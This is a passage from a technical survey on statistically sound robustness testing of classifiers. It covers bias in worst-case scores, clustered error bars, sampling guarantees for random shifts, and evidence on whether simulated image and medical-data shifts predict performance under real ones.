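Suppose a tester scores a classifier on 50 copies, each with its own 1,000 independent cases, and the true accuracy is exactly 85% on every copy, so the true worst case is also 85%. Sampling error will make some scores too high and others too low, and the tester reports the lowest. Each score has a standard deviation of about 1.13 percentage points. The lowest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected minimum is about $85-2.25\times1.13\approx82.5\%$.

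This bias is never upward. Let $\hat A_k$ be the score on copy $k$ and $A_k$ the true accuracy there. The lowest score can't exceed the score on any particular copy, so for every $k$

$$E\big[\min_j \hat A_j\big]\le E[\hat A_k]=A_k.$$

This includes the copy with the lowest true accuracy.

Statisticians usually study this problem for the highest score and call it the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that the candidate that performs best in a noisy comparison tends to look better than it is, especially when it has many close competitors. Similarly, the copy with the lowest score tends to look worse than it is, and the bias is largest when the copies hardly differ. If the true accuracy were instead 70% on one copy and 85% on the other 49, the 70% copy would come last almost every time, and its score would be right on average.

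This bias also grows with the number of copies. In the example, the expected minimum is 83.7% with five copies and 81.3% with 1,000, so a classifier can look less robust only because it was tested on more copies. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found a similar effect when they simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups. Six measures of how unevenly a model performs, including the gap between the best and worst groups, were all too high on average. A tester who compares 15 age groups with 40 languages could therefore conclude that language matters more than age, even if the true differences are equally large.

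Copies with a small effective sample size are especially likely to have the lowest accuracy. At 85% accuracy, a reweighted copy with an effective sample size of 20 has a standard error of about 8 points, so it can easily score below 80% even when nothing is wrong with the classifier.

### Copies made from the same cases

Testers normally make all their perturbed copies from one test set. If that set contains unusually difficult photographs, they will probably be difficult with both blur and noise, and the scores on both copies will be too low. This correlation between the scores reduces the bias of the minimum score.

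Suppose every score has the same standard error $\sigma$, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$. Each error then has a shared part, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a separate part, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores equally, so it can't affect which one is lowest. Only the separate parts matter for the bias, and the expected minimum of the 50 scores becomes

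$$A-2.25\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.8$, this is 83.9% instead of 82.5%.

The shared error doesn't go away, however many copies the tester makes. The average over $K$ copies has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.8$ and 50 copies, the standard error is 1.01 points, only slightly below the 1.13 points for a single copy, and even a million copies would leave it at 1.01. A tester who treated the 50 copies as 50,000 separate cases would report 0.16 points, about a sixth of the correct value.

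Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how much repetition can help when a language model answers each question several times. The same calculation applies to random versions of a test case. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the classifier is right about a random version of case $i$. With $K$ versions of each of $n$ cases, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac1n\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{E[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

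More versions reduce only the second term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the corresponding terms data noise and prediction noise. If the $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using two versions per case instead of one cuts the variance by a third and using four cuts it by half. Adding versions can never cut it by more than two thirds, so a tester who wants a larger reduction needs new cases.

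To get a correct standard error, the tester treats all the versions of a case as one cluster. If every case has the same number of versions, the tester can average the classifier's results over the versions of each case and then compute the ordinary standard error of those $n$ averages. The result is often very different from a standard error that assumes all the versions are independent. MGSM, a mathematics test, consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages. For a real model, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating the 2,500 questions as independent, and 1.62 points when treating the translations of each problem as a cluster. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the one that assumed independence.

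### Intervals for the average and the minimum

Resampling the original cases, known as bootstrapping, gives an interval for the average without a formula for the correlations.

1. Draw $n$ cases from the original test set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every version of each drawn case.
3. Recompute the score on each copy, then the average and the minimum.
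4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The tester must draw original cases, not rows from the copies, because drawing rows would separate versions of the same case. If the test set has several X-rays of each patient, the tester should draw patients.

Pfohl and colleagues used 1,000 resamples of this kind to get intervals for the performance of hospital models on the worst-off group of patients. They identified the worst-off group anew in each resample, so their intervals allow for uncertainty about which group is worst off.

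Resampling can give misleading intervals for a minimum because the observed scores already contain sampling error and resampling adds more. With the 50 independent copies, the minimum of the resampled scores would average about 81.4%, even further below the true 85% than the observed minimum. The interval would almost never reach 85%.

Lum and colleagues showed the same problem with another summary, the variance in accuracy between groups. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance was zero. None of the 95% intervals from 1,000 simulated datasets contained zero. Correcting each resampled variance for one round of sampling error didn't help, but correcting for both rounds raised the share of intervals containing zero to 99.7%.

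An ordinary confidence interval around the lowest score doesn't work either. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that the usual formula is valid for a candidate chosen in advance but not for one chosen because its result was extreme. In the example, the interval would contain the true score of 85% only about a third of the time.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to widen the intervals so that all of them are likely to be correct at once. If each of 50 intervals has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%, even if their errors are correlated. The interval for the worst copy therefore also has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, however the tester picked that copy. The correction increases the margin from 1.96 to 3.29 standard errors, so an observed minimum of 82.5% gets an interval from about 79% to 86%.

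The correction is larger than necessary when the scores are strongly correlated or when most copies are clearly not the worst. Zrnic and Fithian's method corrects mainly for candidates whose scores are close to the extreme, so its interval approaches the ordinary one when a single candidate stands out. They describe it for the highest score, but reversing the signs adapts it to the lowest. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses resampling to construct bounds that hold for all groups simultaneously. According to the paper, adding the same margin to every group's estimate would be impractical because the smallest groups would require a huge one.

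A tester who needs only a lower limit on the minimum accuracy can skip the correction. Which copy has the lowest true accuracy doesn't depend on the observed scores, so the ordinary 95% lower limit for that copy is valid. The lowest of all 50 lower limits can't be higher than that one, so it is also a valid lower limit for the true minimum. With an observed minimum of 82.5%, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the classifier is at least 80.5% accurate on all 50 copies. The downward bias of the observed minimum makes this claim more cautious than necessary.

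### Comparing two classifiers

A comparison of two classifiers is more precise if both use the same cases. Suppose A scores 85% and B 83% on 1,000 cases. If they had used different cases, the difference of 2 points would have a standard error of 1.64 points and could easily be chance. On the same cases, the tester can count the disagreements. If only A is right on a share $b$ of the cases and only B on a share $c$, the difference is $b-c$, with standard error

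$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b=4\%$ and $c=2\%$, the standard error is 0.77 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Cases that both classifiers get right or both get wrong add almost nothing to the uncertainty. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it needs no extra data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models.

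To compare classifiers A and B on averages over perturbed copies, the tester calculates the share of each original case's copies that each classifier gets right, subtracts B's share from A's, and computes the standard error of these differences over the original cases. The tester needs to run both classifiers on the same copies, so if the perturbations are random, the tester should save the altered inputs or the random seeds.

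Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out in the total. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot-control model on simulated household tasks, running each task from the same starting state with and without a perturbation. One change of camera angle left the success rate unchanged, but 8 of the 80 pairs had different outcomes, with four changing from success to failure and four from failure to success. With so few pairs, the result is also compatible with a true change of about 7 percentage points in either direction. Wang and colleagues computed their intervals from 10,000 resamples of whole pairs.

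Worst cases are harder to compare, because the downward bias may differ between the classifiers. Suppose A's true accuracy is 85% on each of 50 independent copies, while B's is 84% on one copy and 95% on the others. A's true worst case is one point better, but its lowest measured score will average about 82.5% and B's about 84%, so B will usually look better. Pfohl and colleagues computed differences in performance on the same resample, which removes much of the shared sampling error but not this difference in bias. The tester can remove the difference in bias by splitting the original cases in half, finding each classifier's worst copy on one half, and comparing the classifiers' scores on those copies using the other half.

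### How much random draws can rule out

When the shift set is too large to test completely, a tester can draw shifts at random from the weighting $\pi$ and report the lowest score. This score may be far above the true minimum, but it supports a limited guarantee.

A single random draw misses the worst 5% of shifts by weight with probability 0.95, and $N$ independent draws all miss them with probability $0.95^N$. This is 5.1% for 58 draws and 4.8% for 59, so 59 draws give at least a 95% chance of including one of the worst 5%. If they do include one, the classifier's accuracy under every shift outside the worst 5% is at least as high as the lowest accuracy found. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the classifier performs at least that well under at least 95% of shifts by weight.

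For any share $\beta$ of worst shifts and any confidence level $\gamma$, the rule is

$$(1-\beta)^N\le 1-\gamma,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log(1-\beta)}.$$

It takes 299 draws to cover 99% of shifts with 95% confidence, and 459 to do so with 99% confidence. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the same numbers for setting limits on contamination. The method goes back to Wilks in 1941 and makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on how many parameters the perturbation model has.

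The guarantee does not cover the remaining shifts. Accuracy could be zero under some of them, and a modest number of draws may well miss a rare shift under which the classifier fails badly.

| Random draws | Share of shifts covered with 95% confidence | Chance of missing a failure that has 1% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 82% |
| 59 | 95% | 55% |
| 100 | 97% | 37% |
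| 299 | 99% | 5% |

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, criticise how engineers use the 59-draw rule to check computer models of nuclear reactors, mainly because the extreme value is unstable. If a second analyst repeats the test with 59 new draws, the new extreme will be worse than the old one half the time. In their simulation of 1,000 such tests, where high values were bad, the highest value ranged from 22 to 132. The 95% confidence holds for a single planned test, but not if a tester repeats the test and reports the most favourable extreme.

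More draws make the result steadier. With 93 draws, the tester can use the second-lowest score for the same guarantee, so a single unusually low score no longer determines the result. With a number of draws between the minimum and 93, such as 80, the tester still has to use the lowest score, which makes the method more cautious than necessary. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) identifies this as a major limitation of Wilks's method.

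Pál and Makai prefer to fix an acceptable limit in advance and count how many random shifts satisfy it. If the user needs 80% accuracy, at least 99 of 100 random shifts must reach it before the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all shifts would reach it.

Less extreme quantiles need fewer draws. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Lehmann and Paromau (2026) studied how a model's performance varies across training runs with different random seeds. They found that 10 to 25 runs can give useful intervals for quantiles, although more extreme quantiles need more runs. The same calculations apply to scores from randomly drawn shifts.

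All these guarantees assume that the tester knows the exact accuracy under each drawn shift. If the original test set is unusually easy and raises every score by 2 points, the reported bound is also 2 points too high, and drawing more shifts won't correct it. To allow for this, the tester can replace each score with a lower limit 1.96 standard errors below it. With 72 draws, the chance of missing the worst 5% of shifts is at most 2.5%, and sampling error adds roughly another 2.5% to the chance that the bound is wrong. The lowest of these limits is then a lower bound on accuracy under 95% of shifts, with about 95% confidence.

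### Searching for the worst shift

A targeted search can find harmful shifts that random draws miss, but it can also select shifts that look harmful only because of noise. Thams and colleagues compared two kinds of search on computer-generated faces, using 31 parameters that change how common attributes such as baldness are. They limited the length of the parameter vector $\delta$ to 2. They could generate new faces under any shift and measure the true accuracy there.

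One method searched for the worst shift directly on reweighted data. For each candidate $\delta$, it weighted validation images to imitate the shift and computed the weighted accuracy. It used a standard optimisation program to search for the $\delta$ with the lowest weighted accuracy.

The other method used a quadratic approximation to the expected loss near the original distribution:

$$E_\delta[\ell]\approx E[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

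Here $g$ is a vector of slopes and $H$ a matrix of curvatures. Thams and colleagues show that both can be written as covariances in the original data, so the tester can estimate them without importance weights. If the classifier makes more errors on bald women than on other women, for example, the slope for baldness among women is positive, and making baldness more common among them raises the expected loss. Fast, reliable algorithms exist for finding the worst $\delta$ of limited length for a quadratic function.

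Thams and colleagues ran both searches on each of 100 simulated validation sets. The table gives the average results. Without a shift, accuracy was 91.2%.

| | Accuracy the search predicted | True accuracy under the shift it found |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Direct search on reweighted data | 82.1% | 88.9% |

The direct search predicted a larger drop, but the approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of the runs. The approximation took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for the direct search.

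The problem came from searching for the lowest reweighted score, not from the reweighting formula. When Thams and colleagues used reweighting only to score the shifts that the approximation had found, its estimates also averaged 86.3% and were about as accurate as the approximation's. The search introduces the bias of the minimum again, this time over a continuous range of candidates instead of 50 copies.

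Suppose a validation set has only five pictures of bald older women, and the classifier happens to get three of them wrong although its true error rate on such pictures is 20%. The direct search measures an error rate of 60% and makes these pictures more common. With 31 parameters to adjust, it can combine many such chance errors. It also favours shifts that put heavy weights on a few images, because scores for those shifts vary most and the lowest scores are the most likely to be flukes. Thams and colleagues suggest that the search was "overfitting" in this way. The shift then does less harm on new images, where the chance errors don't recur.

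The approximation is less vulnerable because its estimates don't depend on large weights. In an example with one normally distributed variable, Thams and colleagues derive the variance of both estimates for a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations. For $\delta=1$, their formulas give a variance of $12.6/n$ for reweighting and $9.75/n$ for the approximation, where $n$ is the sample size. For $\delta=2$, the variances are $924/n$ and $81/n$.

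The approximation is reliable only for small shifts. In the laboratory-testing example, its estimate moved further from the true loss as the change in testing grew, while the reweighting estimate stayed close. For a change in mean age, the variance of the reweighting estimate rose sharply. A tester can use the approximation to find a candidate shift and another method to estimate the loss under it.

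The shift that was more harmful than 400 random ones of the same length was a typical result of the approximation. It raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women who wear lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%, among other changes. The harm came from many small changes in harmful directions. Random shifts rarely align so well with those directions because, as with random noise in images, only a small part of their length, here about $1/\sqrt{31}$ or 18%, typically points in any one direction.

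This is consistent with the draw rule. With 95% confidence, more than 99% of random shifts, weighted by probability, leave accuracy at or above the lowest value found in 400 draws. The more harmful shifts lie in the small remainder, and how much they matter depends on whether real changes resemble random directions. Testing only small shifts also understates the possible damage. When Thams and colleagues raised the limit on the length of $\delta$ from 2 to 8, the approximation found shifts that lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points.

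To correct for overfitting, the tester searches for the worst shift on one part of the test set, then estimates accuracy under that shift on cases not used in the search. This estimate has no selection bias, but it can be noisy if the weights are uneven. New blurred versions of the same photographs don't count as new cases, because the shift was chosen using those photographs. Even an estimate on new cases doesn't rule out a worse shift that the search missed.

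Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for searching and for scoring. Subbaswamy and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the test set into several folds. They use all but one fold to learn which patients belong in the worst subsample, score the remaining fold, repeat this for every fold, and average the results. Their method also gives confidence intervals, which widen as the subsample shrinks. Li, Namkoong and Xia also search and score on separate cases, but they dispute the correction that Subbaswamy and colleagues apply for errors in learning the worst subsample, along with the intervals that depend on it. They say the proof behind the correction contains important mistakes.

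### What to report

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of clusters and the standard error with every score. Readers of a perturbed-copy test need some further details to interpret and repeat it:

- **Test set:** its source, the number of original cases, and any groups of related cases, such as several images of one patient.
- **Shifts:** the perturbation models, the permitted parameter values, the weighting, and whether the tester fixed them before seeing any results. Wang and colleagues, for example, set their severity levels without looking at the robot's success rate.
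- **Copies:** how many there are, how the tester chose them, and the random seeds or the altered data. For reweighted copies, the effective sample size of each.
- **Scores:** the result on the unaltered test set and on every copy, as well as the average and the minimum. For altered inputs, whether "worst" means the worst copy or the worst version of each case.
- **Uncertainty:** intervals that treat versions of the same case as related, and the method used for the minimum.
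- **Search:** whether the worst shift came from a fixed list, random draws or an optimiser, and whether the tester scored it on fresh cases.
- **Comparisons:** paired differences between classifiers, with their intervals.

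## Do results on simulated shifts predict results on real ones?

A hospital that chooses a classifier by its score on perturbed copies of a test set assumes that the score predicts the classifier's performance on patients outside that set. Let $r$ be a real shift, such as the move to that hospital, and let $A_f(r)$ be the accuracy of classifier $f$ under that shift. Testers use scores on the copies to support three claims about $A_f(r)$, each with its own premises.

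| Claim | In symbols | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| The copies rank classifiers correctly | If $f$ scores higher than $g$ on the copies, then $A_f(r)>A_g(r)$ | The copies expose the weaknesses that matter under $r$, and no classifier has had special training on the perturbations |
| A copy predicts the size of the drop | $A_f(s_0)-A_f(s)\approx A_f(s_0)-A_f(r)$ | The simulated shift $s$ resembles $r$ in kind and severity, and the copy's labels are right |
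| The worst case is a lower bound | $\min_{s\in S}A_f(s)\le A_f(r)$ | $r$ lies in the shift set, the tester has found and accurately measured the minimum, and the score is the one that matters in use |

Simulated results that support one claim about real performance may be useless for another. Suppose three classifiers score 70%, 65% and 60% on a perturbed copy of the test set, and 84%, 82% and 80% at a new hospital. The copy ranks them correctly, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but the predicted drops are far too large. Predictions within 2 points of the truth can still put two similar classifiers in the wrong order. A lower bound of 20% on accuracy may hold everywhere without helping anyone choose a classifier.

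Most published evidence consists of correlations. A correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, whatever its slope or height, so it is mainly evidence about ranking.

### Ranking classifiers

The best-known negative result comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were simulated, such as noise, blur and deliberate attacks, while others used unmodified photographs from new sources. One of these sources was ImageNetV2, which researchers had built by repeating the procedure used to create the original ImageNet test set.

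Accuracy on the unaltered test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 very well. For the 78 classifiers with standard training, the points lay almost exactly on a line fitted to the two accuracies on a transformed scale. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) puts the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 at roughly 11–14% and describes the rankings as stable. A tester who only wants to rank classifiers on data of this kind can therefore use the unaltered test set. Perturbed copies are useful for ranking only if they show which classifiers will do better or worse than their accuracy on the unaltered set suggests.

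Taori and colleagues call this difference effective robustness:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=A_f(r)-\beta\big(A_f(s_0)\big),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy under the shift that is typical of standard classifiers with an ordinary accuracy of $x$. If $\beta(80\%)$ is 70%, a classifier that scores 80% on the original test set and 73% on the new one has an effective robustness of 3 points.

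With the standard classifiers left out, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to simulated image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Brightness and Gaussian blur were more informative about new datasets than most other simulated changes, but no single simulated change consistently predicted the results on real ones.

These correlations describe only the part of a classifier's performance that ordinary accuracy fails to predict. High effective robustness is not a sufficient reason to choose a classifier. On one set of neighbouring video frames, networks with adversarial training had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than a ResNet-50 without such training. An exception to the negative result was a network trained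 with two kinds of artificial alteration, which had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) reports a closer relationship using a simpler measure, the plain drop in accuracy. It compares 21 classifiers' drops on simulated corruptions with their drops on five real datasets. For ImageNet-C, the correlation averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.57 with ImageNet-R to 0.86 with ImageNetV2.

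This is consistent with the earlier result, because a plain drop also reflects a network's general quality. The 21 classifiers ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a much larger network trained on additional data. A stronger network may lose less accuracy under any shift, even if its resistance to blur has no effect on real photographs. Laugros and colleagues describe the classifiers' ordinary accuracies as comparable, which limits this effect but may not remove it.

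Their results are more useful for choosing corruptions. They sorted 40 candidates into six categories, such as blurs, spatial changes and colour distortions, according to how far training on one corruption protected a network against another. Drops under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions were from the same category and 0.10 if they were from different ones. They also drew thousands of random benchmarks from the 40 and compared drops on these with drops on the real shifts. The average correlation was 0.67 for benchmarks with three corruptions from each of two categories, and 0.72 for benchmarks with the same number of corruptions spread across all six. Using three from each of the six raised it to 0.75. Among benchmarks of 12 corruptions, the average correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 as the categories became more unequal in size. This supports giving each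 kind of change a fixed weight, however many variants of it the benchmark contains.

Simple corruptions have also had some success at predicting results on real street scenes at night and in bad weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a class such as "road" or "car". All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The real test images came from ACDC, which shows similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog. The simulated test applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to Cityscapes images. A network's score for each class is the number of pixels that both it and the human annotator assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. Its overall score is the mean over the classes.

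The average score over the 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on ACDC, and the score on the worst corruption had a slightly higher one. The average and worst-corruption scores also correlated very strongly with each other, so they gave similar rankings of these networks.

Results for individual corruptions varied much more. The correlation was 0.867 between simulated and real snow, 0.349 between simulated and real fog, and 0.270 between the brightness corruption and real night scenes. Simulated frost, which lays a picture of frost over the image, predicted scores in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. Visual resemblance also did not reliably indicate how well a corruption would predict real results, since simulated snow had the high correlation above but looks quite different from real snow to a person. The weak result for night is less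 surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

Agnihotri and colleagues used only the middle of five severity levels because they considered the mildest too weak and the strongest too strong. That choice may affect how models rank, since *CNS-Bench* (2025) finds that the ranking can change from one level of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption to the next.

Generated images have done better for fog and night. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), Loiseau, Vu and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to turn maps of labelled regions from Cityscapes into street scenes. Adding "in night" or "in snow" to the text prompt changes the conditions, but the map still gives the correct label for every pixel. The team tested 40 segmentation networks on the generated scenes and on real ones.

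The table gives the correlations between scores on simulated shifts and scores on real ones. The figures for simple corruptions come from Agnihotri and colleagues, who tested a different set of networks, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Real condition | Simple corruption | Generated, standard model | Generated, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
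| Night | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Rain | – | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Streets in India | – | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Loiseau and colleagues also checked how well the ordinary Cityscapes score predicted scores on the real shifted images. For fog and Indian streets, it predicted them about as well as the score on images from the standard generator did. For night scenes, the generated-image score had more than twice the correlation with the real score. Simulation therefore helped most where the real shift was large and testers most need it.

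The researchers used no real images of the new conditions to adapt the generator. But Stable Diffusion's original training data presumably included pictures of night and snow, so the method may work less well for conditions that people rarely photograph.

These correlations come from networks that range from weak to strong, whereas a buyer usually chooses among a few good ones. Suppose real scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.85 with simulated scores. Real scores predicted from simulated ones then have a typical error of $10\sqrt{1-0.85^2}\approx5.3$ points. If two networks' predicted scores differ by 5 points, the one with the higher prediction will score higher in reality only about three times in four, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

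In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), a test on generated drone images reliably identified the best of four models for finding road debris, but not the order of the other three. The models ranked in the same order on real and generated images, but allowing for sampling error, the study could confirm the order for only three of the six pairs. Google's Gemini came first in all 10,000 resamples of both sets. In random subsets of 76 of the 200 generated images, the full order matched the real one only 71% of the time.

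### Predicting the size of the drop

A tester can get almost any drop in accuracy from a generic perturbation by changing its severity. Slight blurring may lower a classifier's accuracy by one point and heavy blurring by fifty, so neither result predicts what will happen at a new hospital. To predict the size of a drop, the tester has to simulate a particular real shift.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) simulates shifts in chest X-rays and mammograms. Its generator encodes a patient's image as a set of hidden variables, changes one recorded attribute, such as the make of the scanner, and redraws the image from the same variables. When the scanner is changed, the result should look like an image of the same patient from a different machine.

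The X-ray experiments used classifiers trained to detect pneumonia in images from one group, such as one make of scanner or one sex. Three network designs, three random seeds and two training groups gave 18 classifiers for each kind of shift. The experiments measured how much each classifier's performance changed on generated images and on real images from the other group. For comparison, they also included five simple perturbations, such as blur and higher contrast, each at a fixed strength.

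The table shows how well the predicted changes agreed with the real ones. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two measurements put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Shift in X-rays | Correlation, generated | Correlation, best simple perturbation | $\tau$, generated | $\tau$, best simple perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
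| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 |
| Both together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The high correlation for scanners overstates how well the test distinguished between classifiers. Performance fell when the scanner changed in one direction and rose when it changed in the other, and the generated images gave the right direction for all 18 classifiers. Of the 153 pairs of classifiers, 81 combine one from each direction. If every classifier followed this pattern, all 81 of those pairs are in the right order. A $\tau$ of 0.49 means that about 114 of the 153 pairs are in the right order, which leaves about 33 of the other 72, no better than chance.

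Results on the generated images therefore predicted whether changing the scanner would help or harm, but apparently not which of the nine classifiers facing the same change would be affected most. Those nine differed only in network design and random seed, so the change may have affected them almost equally.

Average errors give more direct evidence about the size of the changes. Stammel and colleagues measured performance on X-rays by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises what fraction of a classifier's alarms are correct at different thresholds. For the scanner change that lowered performance, the prediction from generated images was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 to 0.045 for the simple perturbations. For the change that raised performance, the error was 0.032, about the same as the 0.031 for blur.

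The results for classifying breast density in mammograms were weaker, with a correlation of 0.69 between predicted and real changes in AUC. Predictions from the generated images had the right direction in 96% of cases but underestimated the drops. On one older scanner, the average error was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 of the best simple perturbation. On another scanner, it was only 0.003, compared with 0.013 for the best simple perturbation.

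The generator was trained on images of the target groups, including those from the "new" scanners, but not on images of the evaluation patients or on any diagnoses. The method therefore replaces labelled target data with unlabelled target data, and these results don't show that it can predict the effect of a scanner whose images nobody has collected. Stammel and colleagues also say that their findings don't imply accurate prediction for arbitrary unseen conditions.

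The real shifts were also simpler than a move to another hospital. The researchers selected real X-rays to match the original test set in patient age and the frequency of pneumonia, and real mammograms to match it in the frequencies of the four density classes. This matching isolates the effect of the scanner or the patient's sex, but a new hospital may differ in all these respects at once.

Other evidence suggests that information about the target is important. 3S Testing's good estimates for British and Brazilian patients relied on the real distributions of a few features in those countries. In the drone study, all four models scored lower and raised more false alarms on the generated images than on the real ones. A developer who had relied on the generated images would have chosen the right model but underestimated its performance on real images.

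Simulated images can be informative even when they are easy to tell apart from real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) studies image classifiers trained only on generated images. Their error on generated images gave at least a rough indication of their error on real ones, although another network could tell the two apart with very high confidence. A large proxy A-distance between simulated and real data is therefore not enough to dismiss a test. But according to the paper, anyone who selects models using only generated images can fail to see that a model performs poorly on real ones.

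### The worst case as a lower bound

If the real shift belongs to the shift set, accuracy under it can't, by definition, be lower than the true minimum over the set. In practice, though, the real shift may fall outside the set, and the test may not find the true minimum.

Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their sepsis study against a second hospital. The classifier was trained on emergency department records from Hospital A, where doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients. Doctors at Hospital B, in the same network, ordered it for 23%. The two hospitals had similar patients and sepsis rates.

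The researchers used 10,000 patients from Hospital A to estimate the classifier's accuracy on its worst subsamples, again letting only the ordering of tests change. In the worst subsample containing 39% of patients, the ordering rate was 23%, the same as at Hospital B. This subsample contained about four-fifths of the tested patients and a third of the untested ones. The classifier was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A. Its accuracy at Hospital B was close to the estimate for this subsample and well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

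This result is encouraging, since the real accuracy could easily have been far below the estimate. But the researchers chose the subsample size by looking at Hospital B's ordering rate, and someone who didn't know that rate would have had to guess how large a shift to allow for. The hospitals were also similar in other respects, which made the real shift likely to lie close to the shift set.

The check was also undemanding because only 2.1% of Hospital A's patients had sepsis, so a program that always answered "no sepsis" would have been 97.9% accurate. Accuracy mostly reflects the results for patients without the disease, so a bound on it gives little assurance about missed cases. Subbaswamy and colleagues report that even doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

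They conclude that their curves accurately show how performance changes under worst-case shifts. One pair of hospitals in one network is weak support for such a general conclusion. A bound that fails at half of all hospitals would still pass a single check half the time. To claim with 95% confidence that a bound holds at 95% or more of hospitals, a tester would have to find that it holds at all of 59 randomly chosen ones.

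Reweighting can also misrepresent the change the tester wants to simulate. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that a reweighted copy imitates a new testing policy only if the fixed variables account for whatever influences both the ordering of tests and the other variables. Suppose doctors test only patients who look ill, the records don't say how patients look, and the classifier is wrong about 10% of ill-looking patients and 30% of the others. A copy in which everyone has had the test then contains only ill-looking patients, so the tester expects an error rate of 10%. But if a real hospital tests everyone and half its patients look ill, the error rate will be 20%, assuming that the test result itself doesn't affect the classifier.

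A worst case for one measure of performance may not be a worst case for another. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) examines models used to allocate scarce resources, for example by selecting a fixed number of people. Under cross-entropy (log loss), the worst shift gives more weight to people far from the model's decision boundary, but a different shift may do the most damage to the selection. The paper finds that changing the allocation task can make models vulnerable to shifts that had not seemed the worst. A clinic that selects 100 patients for follow-up calls therefore can't rely on a bound on average loss to tell it how badly a shift could affect its selection.

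There is indirect evidence that common shift sets leave out important real shifts in tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) cites earlier work in which training for the worst case over a set of distributions was ineffective against real shifts in tables. Such training did help the online retailer with its changing customers, so it doesn't always fail. In the earlier work, it may have failed because the sets didn't contain the real changes in how labels depended on inputs. Training can fail for other reasons too, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of estimated bounds with real scores.

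### What no perturbed copy can show

Even a well-designed test gives no information about failures that occur only outside its shift set. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed for the final stage of training. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for photographs from the four camera types in the training data, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly for a fifth type. Reweighting photographs from the first four types can't reveal this difference, because none of them shows what the fifth type does to an image.

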